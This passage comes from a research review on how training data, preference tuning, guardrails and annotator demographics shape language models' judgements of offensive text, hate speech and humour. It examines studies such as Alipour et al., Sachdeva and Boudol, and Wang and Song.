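These gaps may arise because the guardrails react to sexual content rather than to the identities themselves. The rates cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, and those filters look for different things. C4's blocklist, which consists mostly of sexual vocabulary, flagged 77% of the sentences about transgender people in this set, compared with 49% of those about cisgender people.

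Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central America, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of the Central American sentences contained a word from the blocklist, while a filter trained on posts from banned Reddit communities flagged only 0.4% of them. A batch of sexual advertisements would produce this pattern whichever region they named, so Llama Guard may be reacting to sexual content rather than to the region. Replacing the region's name in these sentences and running Llama Guard again could show how much the name matters.

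Stranisci and colleagues also showed two linguistics students 500 of the sentences and asked which they would delete from training data. The students would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. These percentages probably overstate the systems' mistakes, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. The students were also judging what belongs in training data, whereas a guardrail decides what a chatbot may say to a user.

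### What happens when the pretraining text changes

A skewed collection of text does not necessarily produce a skewed model. Dodge and colleagues found that 73% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" in C4 had positive associations, compared with 66% near "Arab". A question-answering model based on T5 showed the same bias when it had to guess, for example, which of two women was a bad driver. The match suggests that the text biased the model, but Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show this.

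Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, ran the necessary kind of experiment for toxicity. They pretrained 28 models of the same size, each with 1.5 billion adjustable parameters, on differently filtered text. To remove toxic pages, they used scores from Perspective API. They then trained the models on the same labelled examples and tested how well they recognised toxic text. In a separate test, they measured how readily each model wrote such text itself. The table compares models trained on filtered versions of C4 with one trained on all of it:

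| Pages removed before pretraining | Data kept | Recognising toxic text | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages with a toxicity score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Pages containing a word from C4's blocklist | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| The least toxic pages | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

Filtering toxic text out of the training data made models less likely to write it but also worse at spotting it, probably because they had fewer examples of how people phrase insults. The loss was concentrated in the harder tests. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, a hate-speech dataset designed to fool classifiers, but by less than a point on Toxigen, another hate-speech dataset.

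In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed more than half of C4 with a filter for low-quality writing, and recognition of toxic text did not get worse. This counts against the simpler explanation that losing training data of any kind weakens recognition.

The smaller changes are less certain. The paper gives two sets of scores for models trained on all of C4, and they differ by almost two points on one test, so an improvement of 1.4% could be noise, but a fall of 5.2% probably is not. The figures for generating toxic text are also partly circular, because Perspective API both filtered the training text and scored the models' output.

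Longpre and colleagues' experiment shows that filtering can weaken a model's ability to detect abuse. They did not break the results down by group, so the experiment does not show whether some groups lose more protection than others.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) compared how left-leaning and right-leaning training text affect hate-speech detection. They gave copies of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, extra pretraining on one kind of text or the other, taken from news sites or Reddit. They first used a classifier to remove potentially hateful posts, so any effect would come mostly from ordinary partisan writing. They then used the same labelled examples to train every copy to detect hate speech.

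Overall performance hardly changed. Balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless texts equal weight, ranged only from 88.3% to 88.8% on one of the two hate-speech datasets. The results differed more when Feng and colleagues separated the texts by target:

| Target of the text | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
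| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The copies trained on left-leaning text scored one or two points higher at detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues report that the copies trained on right-leaning text tended to do better at detecting hatred of dominant groups such as men and White people. For men, though, the best and worst scores both came from right-leaning text. The overall scores had margins of error of a few tenths of a point, and scores for a single group are probably less precise, so the smallest gaps mean little.

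These copies differed only in the partisan text they were trained on, so the result is good evidence that pretraining can change which groups a classifier protects best. The effect was small, and a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed it. The model is also old and far smaller than today's chatbots, which are trained on much more text and then preference-tuned.

Combining the partisan copies into one classifier raised balanced accuracy from 88.8%, the best single copy's score, to 90.2%. Feng and colleagues credit the variety of perspectives. But combining models often improves accuracy, and Feng and colleagues don't compare the combined classifier with one built from the same number of copies that share a political leaning.

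### From skewed labels to a skewed classifier

Labels affect a classifier more directly, because it is trained to reproduce them. In an invented example, annotators label 1,000 harmless posts in African American English and 1,000 in White Mainstream English, and wrongly mark 200 of the first group and 100 of the second as offensive. A classifier trained on these labels learns features that help predict them. Leaving out "is", as in "he running late", is more common in the first group, so it becomes a weak sign of offence. The classifier then gives higher offence scores to new posts that leave out "is", including harmless ones.

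Testing the classifier against the same annotators' labels would not reveal the problem.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found evidence for each step of this process. In several widely used datasets, features of African American English correlated with higher toxicity ratings. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or was written by someone who identified as African American. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive.

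The first two findings are correlations, and the way researchers collect posts could produce some of the pattern. Wang and colleagues found that 73 of the 135 datasets they surveyed used keyword searches to gather text. If a search term is a slur in one dialect and a friendly word in another, the search will collect many friendly posts in the second dialect alongside real abuse. An annotator who sees only the word may mark both as offensive.

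The experiment with annotators is stronger evidence because the researchers changed what annotators knew about a tweet and the labels changed with it, but it doesn't show why. Knowing the dialect may have helped annotators understand what the writer meant, or it may have made them reluctant to seem prejudiced. The new labels would be more accurate in the first case but not necessarily in the second. The experiment also looked only at labels, so it doesn't show how much fairer a classifier trained on the new labels would be.

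Recruiting more Black annotators might not solve the problem, because the studies of American annotators described earlier tied ratings of African American English to politics rather than race. To correct for this, a developer would need to know annotators' politics, which is almost never available. More than half of the datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey do not describe their annotators at all. Thirty-three report age and 33 report gender, but only three report political leanings.

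Some labels now come from other language models. For *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) built a filter for historical books and newspapers by having Llama 3.1 rate two million passages for violence and several kinds of prejudice, then training a smaller classifier on part of those ratings. They also tried GPT-3.5, which tended to rate passages as less toxic than people did, and Claude 3 Haiku, which often gave the highest rating when people did not. Using either would have changed what the filter removed. They chose Llama 3.1 partly because it matched human ratings well, but those human ratings covered only 15 passages. If Llama 3.1 has a bias that those passages did not reveal, the filter can pass it on to every model trained on the filtered text.

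### What preference tuning adds

In one common form of preference tuning, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to reflect people's preferences. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This makes the chatbot less likely to tell jokes that raters tend to dislike, whether they find them cruel or just don't get them.

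The raters who produce preference data are usually crowd workers. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rejected Dialects* that, for most preference data, information about the raters is limited to scattered documentation and general surveys of crowd work. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a particular group's taste dominates.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 openly available reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to translate the requests and answers into African American English, then checked whether each model still rated the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for every model, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. For example, when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model rated a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN. After the translation dropped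 "is", it rated the answer with the PIN higher.

The translations may explain some of the drop. In an earlier evaluation, speakers of African American English rated one part of the translation method only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model might give worse results on awkward text in any dialect.

A second test supports this suspicion. Mire and colleagues compared the scores of matched texts in the two dialects. With the rule-based translations, all 17 reward models scored White Mainstream English higher, often by a wide margin. With texts that people had written in African American English, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American English version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. This test is also imperfect, because those texts were mostly social media posts with no request attached, which is not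 what a reward model normally scores. But it gives little support to the idea that reward models generally penalise natural African American English.

Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 models preferred a reply in White Mainstream English, even when the request was in African American English. This may be less of a fault than it sounds, since in a study they cite, speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Those ratings concern the dialect a chatbot replies in, which is a separate issue from whether it understands African American English.

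A shortage of African American English in preference data is one plausible cause of the lower accuracy. Mire and colleagues found that such text was scarce but did not train reward models with more of it to see whether accuracy improved. Their requests tested general helpfulness and safety, so the results provide little evidence of how reward models treat insults or jokes.

Company policy adds another influence, because developers decide which kinds of text count as harmful. The audit by Stranisci and colleagues offers some evidence from guardrails. The fourteen risk categories of Llama Guard come from the usage policy of Meta, its developer. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a category for politically sensitive topics, and MD-Judge uses a scheme from academic research. Stranisci and colleagues gave all three guardrails the same sentences, which none of the pretraining filters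 had flagged, and recorded the reasons for each objection:

| Guardrail | Most common reasons for an objection |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Intellectual property (35%), privacy (34%) |
| Qwen3Guard | Non-violent illegal acts (24%), politically sensitive topics (23%) |
| MD-Judge v0.1 | Unfair representation and toxicity (75%) |

The guardrails also differ in their training data and underlying models, so policy may not explain every difference. Policy does limit the reasons for flagging a joke, since a guardrail with no category for political sensitivity can't flag one for that reason. This evidence is about the systems around a chatbot, and it doesn't show how much policy influenced the raters whose choices were used to tune the chatbot itself.

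### The thinner evidence on humour

There is much less causal evidence about how training data affects a model's judgements of humour than its judgements of offence. Longpre and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Sap and colleagues all ran experiments on what affects judgements of toxic, hateful or offensive text, but none of them measured how funny a model rates a joke.

The closest evidence is a single joke about priests who sexually abuse children, which Feng and colleagues' dataset labels as hate speech against Christians. The original RoBERTa and both copies trained further on left-leaning text classified it as not hateful, while both copies trained further on right-leaning text classified it as hateful. Partisan text changed how the model classified this joke, but Feng and colleagues chose it to illustrate their results, so it can't show how often that happens. The test also covered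 only whether the joke was hateful, not whether it was funny.

Other effects on humour are likely but untested. A blocklist that deletes any page with a swear word will delete many comedy scripts and rap lyrics, so the model may understand their humour less well. Researchers have examined whether models give higher humour scores to harmful jokes, but such a link would not show which stage of training produced it.

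Researchers could test the effect of training data directly by training copies of one model on funniness ratings from different groups and comparing how the copies rank new jokes. The HaHackathon ratings could support such a test for age and gender, though any difference might be hard to detect because those annotators agreed so little about what was funny. Two copies trained on ratings from random halves of the annotators would also rank jokes somewhat differently, so researchers would need to measure that difference before attributing a gap to age or gender.

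## Whose judgements of offence does a model match by default?

When a prompt names no group, most models tested so far match White annotators' judgements of offence somewhat better than Black annotators'. No other difference between groups has held up across datasets. In many studies, even this difference looks larger than it is because the datasets contain far more White annotators than Black ones.

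### How researchers compare a model with each group

Researchers ask the model the same question the annotators answered, without mentioning any group. For each text, they average the labels within each group of annotators, such as Black annotators and White annotators. They then correlate the model's labels with each group's averages across all the texts. If the correlation is .66 for White annotators and .56 for Black annotators, the model's default perspective is closer to the White annotators'.

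Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and ignores how high they are on average. If Black annotators rated every text exactly one point higher than White annotators did, a model would have the same correlation with both groups. It could still flag comments at the White annotators' threshold and miss some that Black annotators would want flagged.

Researchers also need to check whether chance could have produced the gap. The usual test for comparing two correlations assumes that they come from separate samples, but these two share the model's labels. If a sample happens to include many sarcastic comments that the model misreads, both correlations drop and the gap between them may barely change. The usual test ignores this and so overstates the uncertainty about the gap. Steiger's Z, published in 1980, allows for the overlap:

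Z = (z₁ − z₂) × √(n − 3) / √(2 − 2c)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two correlations after a standard transformation, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), and n is the number of texts. The term c estimates how closely chance errors in the two correlations move together, which depends largely on the correlation between the two groups' averages. Suppose there are 300 texts, the correlations are .66 and .56, and the groups' averages correlate at .6. Then c is about .44 and Z is 2.6, and chance would produce a difference at least this large less than 1% of the time. The usual test sets c to 0 and gives a Z of 1.95, just below the conventional cut-off of 1.96.

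Researchers can also check the gap with a bootstrap interval. They draw labels at random from the ones they have, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap, typically 1,000 times. If the middle 95% of the results includes zero, the gap may be due to chance.

Neither method corrects for unequal numbers of annotators. A model will usually correlate better with an average of many people's labels than with one person's, because the average is less noisy. In *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), the median annotator's ratings of chatbot safety correlated at .51 with the average of all 112 annotators, while the average of three random annotators correlated at .72.

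Averaging labels could create a large gap between a model's correlations with two groups, even if the groups don't differ at all. Suppose any two annotators' labels correlate at .3, whatever their race, and each text has one Black annotator and six White ones. A model whose labels correlate at .8 with the opinion all the annotators share would correlate at .44 with the Black annotators' labels and .68 with the average of the White annotators' labels.

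### Why early studies disagreed

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, recruited 484 volunteers through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves. The volunteers judged whether 300 texts from DynaHate were hate speech. GPT-4's answers correlated at .39 with those of Asian annotators, .38 with White, .37 with Black and .31 with Latino annotators. The correlation for Asian annotators is only .01 higher than for White annotators, though later papers cite this result as evidence that models match Asian Americans best. Santy and colleagues tested whether each correlation differed from zero, but not whether they differed from one another.

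Some of the comparisons between countries use very few labels. GPT-4's correlation with people living in Baltic countries was .75, but that figure comes from 14 labels. Its correlation with people living in English-speaking countries was .42, based on 3,819 labels.

The order of the groups also changed between classifiers, even with the same texts and volunteers. Perspective API matched White annotators (.29) slightly less well than Black annotators (.32), while Rewire API, another commercial hate-speech detector, matched White annotators (.56) much better than Black annotators (.36). Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align mostly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. Several of their results fit this conclusion, but GPT-4's results on hate speech give little support for a preference by race.

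Two other teams compared models with the annotators of POPQUORN, the dataset of Reddit comments described earlier, and got different results for gender. One found the closest match with White people and women. The other, in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2025), found a closer match with White than with Black annotators but no closer match with women than with men.

### The gap that recurred in five datasets

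Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, tried to settle the conflict by running the same test on five datasets with 219,359 labels in total. They used 2024 versions of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, along with Solar-10.7B, a smaller open model. Each model answered the annotators' question and briefly explained its answer. The table shows GPT-4o mini's correlation with each group's average labels:

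| Dataset | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | .72 | .80 | – | – | .76 | .77 |
| NLPositionality | .41 | .66 | .65 | .59 | .63 | .67 |
| POPQUORN | .42 | .67 | .48 | – | .58 | .61 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | .42 | .47 | .39 | .43 | .44 | .46 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | .45 | .59 | .49 | .61 | .59 | .56 |

In every dataset, GPT-4o mini matched Black annotators less well than White ones, and the bootstrap interval for the gap excluded zero. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar showed the same pattern, although Solar's gap in the NLPositionality data was not significant by Steiger's Z after correction for multiple comparisons. Alipour and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two of the datasets, and it also matched Black annotators less well (.75 against .81, and .40 against .64).

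The other gaps were inconsistent. GPT-4o mini matched women significantly better than men in the Measuring Hate Speech data but significantly worse in the Social Bias Inference Corpus. The interval for gender included zero in the other three datasets, including POPQUORN, so the earlier dispute about gender may have been over a difference too small to measure reliably there. The gap between Hispanic and White annotators also changed direction across datasets. Correlations were clearly lower for Asian annotators than for White annotators in three datasets, but not in the NLPositionality data, the source of the claim about Asian Americans.

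Unequal numbers of annotators probably explain part of the Black–White gap. POPQUORN has about eight labels per comment, roughly six from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. Its correlations of .42 for Black annotators and .67 for White annotators are close to those in the invented example, where the groups had identical opinions. The comparison is rough, because comments that no Black annotator labelled drop out of the Black average. When Alipour and colleagues used each group's majority label instead of its average, the correlation with White annotators in POPQUORN fell from .67 to .56, while the correlation with Black annotators barely changed. This makes sense if many comments have only one Black annotator, since one person's label is both the average and the majority.

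The number of annotators per item cannot fully explain why the gap varies between datasets. The gap was smallest in the Measuring Hate Speech data, where White annotators gain less from averaging because each comment has only about two labels. But the Social Bias Inference Corpus also has few labels per post, and its gap was nearly three times as large.

### What predicts agreement with a single annotator

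Alipour and colleagues also examined individual labels, which avoids the averaging problem. They used logistic regression to predict whether the model's answer would exactly match an individual annotator's, which it did about 60% of the time. Their measure of fit, pseudo-R², is 0 when the predictors don't help and rises as the predictions improve. With the annotator's gender and ethnicity as predictors, it was .015 for GPT-4o mini. The regression also included the label's dataset as a predictor, so this figure overstates the role of demographics.

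If GPT-4o mini has a 60% chance of agreeing with a White annotator, this regression implies a chance of about 58% for a Black annotator and 56% for an Asian one. These gaps look far smaller than those between the correlations. However, 91% of the labels come from two datasets, so the regression is weak evidence about POPQUORN, where the gap between correlations was widest.

Alipour and colleagues then added three factors that might differ between groups for reasons unrelated to demographics.

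A text's difficulty is how evenly its annotators' labels spread across the possible answers. The model agreed much less with annotators on more difficult texts, partly because it can match only one of five annotators if they all give different answers. Difficulty could therefore produce a false gap between groups if one group happened to receive more of the difficult texts.

Sensitivity is how strict an annotator is compared with others who labelled the same text. Stricter annotators agreed with the model more often, perhaps because developers train models to discourage offensive content.

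Annotators whose labels were closer to the average for their gender or ethnicity agreed with the model more often. This measure of within-group agreement has a weakness when groups are small. If the average includes the annotator's own label, the only Black annotator of a text will always agree perfectly with their group.

The expanded regression also included the annotator's own label, since a model that often answers "offensive" will tend to match anyone else who does. Pseudo-R² rose to .213. Alipour and colleagues correctly conclude that these factors account for more of the variation in agreement than demographics do, but that doesn't mean the factors explain the gap between Black and White annotators. After the additions, the gap grew for Solar and for GPT-4o mini, where it went from about two percentage points to three in the example above. It shrank and lost statistical significance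 only for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### Should researchers control for strictness?

If some annotators in a group are strict by temperament, researchers should remove the effect of their strictness, which can distort the results of small groups. Black annotators make up 4% of the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which had 280 annotators. If that share refers to people rather than labels, there were only 11 or 12 of them, and two unusually strict people could noticeably change the group's results.

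But a group may be stricter because its members have more experience of abuse or know better what a phrase implies. If the higher ratings from Black annotators in POPQUORN reflect what Black readers in general find offensive, controlling for strictness removes part of what the researchers set out to measure.

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter:

| Group | Model agrees with strict annotators | Model agrees with lenient annotators | Share who are strict | Overall agreement |
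|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 52% | 30% | 58% |
| B | 66% | 46% | 50% | 56% |

The model agrees with group B two points less often than with group A overall, but six points less often among equally strict people. The overall gap is smaller because group B has more strict members, and the model agrees with strict people more often. The same may have happened in Alipour and colleagues' data, where the gap grew for two models after they controlled for sensitivity. However, they added all the factors at once, so the growth could have another cause.

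A company choosing a moderation model needs the overall figure, because its users will judge posts by their own thresholds. The six-point gap is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the model misjudges which texts offend group B, regardless of how strict B is. Studies should report both figures. Statistical models such as the one in *Rating the Raters* (2026), which estimates an annotator's severity separately from how hateful a text is, could help them do so.

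### A test in which everyone judged every text

Movva and colleagues used a design that deals with unequal group sizes. In their version of the DICES data described earlier, all 112 annotators had rated every conversation for safety, so no group could have received harder conversations than another.

One study divided annotators into ten groups by race and gender and correlated GPT-4's ratings with each group's average. It then shuffled the annotators' demographic labels 5,000 times and recalculated the correlations to see how well GPT-4 would match random groups of the same sizes. GPT-4's correlations with the ten real groups all fell within the range that the random groups produced.

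This doesn't show that GPT-4 matches every group equally well. For Latina women, the range for random groups was .44 to .64, so a sizeable real difference could go undetected. Results for Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were similarly uncertain. The safety ratings are also only partly about offence, so a model could match groups equally well overall but not on offence.

Individuals varied a great deal in how well they matched GPT-4, even within demographic groups. The standard deviation of their correlations with the model was .107 across all annotators and between .075 and .132 within groups, so race and gender did not largely determine how well a person matched it.

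Sometimes GPT-4 disagreed with most annotators, whatever their background. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that most annotators considered safe. In 15 of these, the chatbot had made a biased statement that annotators did not see as harmful, such as a flattering stereotype, or had replied neutrally to a hateful remark. GPT-4 also rated 27 conversations safe that most annotators considered unsafe, and 17 of these involved harmless-looking advice on topics such as health or money. The group a model matches by default is therefore only the closest of those tested, and the model may apply a standard that few people in any of them share.

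GPT-4 also could not predict where groups would differ. Movva and colleagues asked it whether White annotators or those of another race would find a given conversation more unsafe. Its answers were almost uncorrelated with the actual differences.

### Results on newer models

The gap persists in newer models but is small for offence. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 openly available models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. Eleven were base models, which have only been pretrained. The other 12 had also been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to respond to requests. The models rated Reddit comments from POPQUORN for offensiveness, emails for politeness and tweets for intimacy.

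Occhipinti and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the five possible answers with the distribution of answers in each group, rather than using correlations. Two groups can have the same average but different distributions. For one angry comment about abortion laws, two of four men chose the second point on the scale and two chose the third. Two of four women chose the first point, one chose the third and one chose the fifth. The averages are the same, but the answers in one group would have to move by one point on average to match those in the other.

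Occhipinti and colleagues convert this distance into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match and each point of distance subtracts 0.25. Unlike a correlation, the score falls if a model ranks texts correctly but rates them all too harshly.

Across the three tasks, the instruction-tuned models matched White annotators better than Black annotators by an average of .047, or about a fifth of a point on the scale. On offensiveness alone, the difference was .023, or about a tenth of a point, and nine of the 12 models matched White annotators better. Gender made almost no difference. Across all tasks, the models matched college-educated annotators best, as Santy and colleagues had concluded, but on offensiveness nine of the 12 were closest to annotators with no more than a high-school education.

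Occhipinti and colleagues checked the effect of group size by keeping one random label per group for each text. The base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' racial gaps also shrank, but every model still matched White annotators better across the three tasks combined. This is the best evidence that the racial gap is more than a side effect of having fewer Black annotators, but it isn't conclusive for offensiveness alone.

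The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters, and the study includes none of the leading commercial chatbots. Like several earlier studies, it uses the POPQUORN annotators, only about 30 of whom are Black. If those 30 people are unusual, every new model tested against them will show a similar gap.

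## Do the group targeted and the words used change how readily a model flags a text?

Language models flag comments about some groups more readily than comments about others, and moderation tools often flag harmless posts that contain a slur or even the word "gay". The causes are harder to establish, because comments about different groups also differ in content and researchers usually measure models against human raters who have biases of their own.

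The correlations in the previous section can't answer this question, because they don't measure flagging thresholds.

### A common scale for people and models

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol compare flagging thresholds directly. They use the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which people answered ten questions about each social media comment. The questions range from whether the comment is negative or disrespectful to whether it calls for killing many members of a group. Most have five possible answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

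Sachdeva and Boudol analyse the answers with a Rasch model, a kind of statistical model with roots in ability testing. For any two neighbouring answers, it estimates the odds that a rater picks the more hateful one. The odds are the chance of that answer divided by the chance of the other, so a 50% chance gives odds of 1. The equation uses the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = comment score − item difficulty − rater severity − response threshold

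- The **comment score** is how hateful the comment is. A higher score makes every rater more likely to pick the more hateful answer.
- **Item difficulty** is how hateful a comment must be before raters tend to agree with a particular question. A question about genocide should have a higher difficulty than one about insults.
- **Rater severity** is the rater's own flagging threshold. The name is misleading, because a rater with high severity flags less, not more.
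- The **response threshold** is how hard it is to move up from one answer to the next, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree".

The scale is measured in logits. If two raters judge the same comment and one has a severity 0.7 logits lower, that rater's odds of picking the more hateful answer are about twice as high (e^0.7). So if the higher-severity rater has a 50% chance of picking it, the lower-severity rater has a chance of about 67%. The same difference raises a 10% chance to only 18%, and a 90% chance to 95%, so differences in severity matter most for borderline comments.

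### Most people flag less than the models do

Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the comment scores and item difficulties from human ratings alone. They then held those values fixed and calculated where nine language models fell on the human scale, using 70 comments that more than 200 people each had rated. All nine models flagged more readily than the median human. The last column below converts each model's severity into the chance that it picks the more hateful of two answers when a rater with a severity of 0 would pick it half the time:

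| Model | Severity (logits) | Chance of the more hateful answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 78% |

The gap between models and people depended on the question. All nine models were even readier to call a comment "hate speech" than their overall severity would predict, but they were generally less ready to agree that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the extreme questions literally but call almost any negative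 language near a mention of an identity group "hate speech". They suspect safety training is the cause but don't test this.

More capable models tended to flag less. Across 33 models, severity correlated at .52 with scores on a general capability index, so capability is associated with about 27% of the variation in severity. Better judgement may not be the reason, since more capable models also tend to be newer, and developers may have changed how they tune models over time.

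A model's threshold can also depend on the order of the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly less likely to pick the more hateful answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the change was equivalent to about 0.61 logits, which would raise its severity from −0.76 to about −0.15, a higher threshold than that of any model in the table.

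### Thresholds for different targets

To see whether thresholds depend on the target, Sachdeva and Boudol had the same nine models rate 5,990 comments. They added a term to the equation for every pairing of a model with one of 14 target groups. Of these 126 terms, 82 were significant. Even with a lenient 10% cut-off, chance would produce only about 13. Several patterns stood out:

- All nine models had lower thresholds for comments targeting Muslims, and most did for comments targeting Jewish people.
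- The models generally had higher thresholds for comments targeting gay people.
- For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds, while the less capable ones had lower thresholds.

These thresholds are relative to human ratings, so they can't show whether the models or the people are biased. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) report in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* that only 56 of the roughly 8,000 annotators of the same corpus who stated a religion were Muslim. If the other annotators overlooked some hostility towards Muslims, a model that recognised it would appear to have too low a threshold.

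The comments also differed from one target group to the next. For example, if those about Muslims mentioned violence more often, a model that reacted strongly to violence would seem to be reacting to the mention of Muslims.

### When the annotator's identity meets the target's

Giorgi and colleagues tested whether human labels depend on the combination of annotator and target. They paired each label from people with a given characteristic with labels that other people gave to the same post. In an invented example, 100 such pairs compare women's and men's labels on posts attacking gay people. The two labels match in 80 pairs, the woman rates the post as more hateful in 15, and the man does in five. The prevalence of bias is 20%, because 20 pairs disagree. Its intensity is (15 − 5) / 20, or 0.5. An intensity of 1 would mean that the woman rated the post as more hateful in every disagreement.

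Labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations of annotator and target characteristics (46%). Annotators and targets could share 29 characteristics. Annotators who shared the target's characteristic flagged significantly more than others did for ten of these and significantly less for six, so people were not consistently more sensitive to attacks on their own group.

The figure of 900 is less striking than it sounds because many of the combinations overlap, since one person can count as young, liberal and atheist at once. The pairing method also gives a few posts great weight. A post with 200 labels, split evenly between two groups, produces 10,000 pairs, while a post with four labels produces at most four. The corpus contains both kinds, so the about 70 heavily rated comments may dominate some results.

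Giorgi and colleagues then had Solar-10.7B label the posts again while impersonating each human annotator, with a prompt that gave the person's age, gender, race, religion and other traits. Only 65 of the 1,950 combinations showed a significant difference. In 36 combinations, both the people and the model showed a significant difference, but the direction and intensity of the model's bias were almost unrelated to the people's (r = −.105). With only 36 cases, a moderate correlation is still possible, but a strong one is very unlikely.

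Solar may have had little chance to imitate anyone, as it is a small model that matched human labels only 66% of the time without a persona. The prompt also told it to count slurs against any person or group as hate speech, and a fixed rule like this limits how much an annotator's identity can affect the label. Three other small models gave similar results. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) found a clearer effect in a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which identified hate against six minority groups more accurately when it impersonated a member of the targeted group than when it impersonated an outsider. However, this comparison measured accuracy and does not show that the model reproduced real differences between people.

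### The same sentence about seven groups

An identity swap test avoids comparing different comments. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) uses 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published set of test cases for hate-speech detectors. Each template appears in seven versions that differ only in the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. By HateCheck's labels, 325 of the templates are hateful and 96 are not.

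In September 2026, Wang and Song tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had balanced accuracy above 95% overall. But Hy4's rate of missed hate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for the other six groups on the same templates, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. Hy4 missed the sentence "Women are just so sickening", for example. It also missed hostility towards immigrants more often, by 2.9 points.

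The models did not miss significantly more or less hate against Muslims or gay people. The patterns that Sachdeva and Boudol found for those groups may therefore come partly from the content of the comments or from the human ratings. This evidence is weak, however, because the two studies tested different models, and because HateCheck's sentences are so blunt that most models catch nearly all of them, so a low threshold for flagging could raise the detection rate only slightly.

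Wang and Song also compared the models' explanations. When Hy4 missed a hateful sentence about women, it often described the sentence as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual. When it flagged the same sentence about another group, it tended to cite the group's protected status. This contrast appeared in 22 of 30 templates. Wang and Song conclude that the model applies a different concept of hate speech when the targets are women.

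The explanations are weaker evidence than the missed sentences. A model that has just called a sentence harmless will usually explain that it doesn't attack a group, whichever group the sentence names, so explanations for misses will inevitably differ somewhat from those for correct flags. The models also didn't treat personal attacks as harmless in general. In many of the errors that all four shared, they labelled abuse against individuals as hate speech, though HateCheck does not count it as such.

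Changing the group may also change what some sentences mean. "I really can't stand women like you" could more easily come from a quarrel between two people than the same sentence about disabled people. This ambiguity doesn't justify the failure to flag "Women are just so sickening."

### Harmless posts with suspicious words

By contrast, most differences between groups in the false flagging of harmless sentences disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical templates. The apparent differences in the full test set came largely from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

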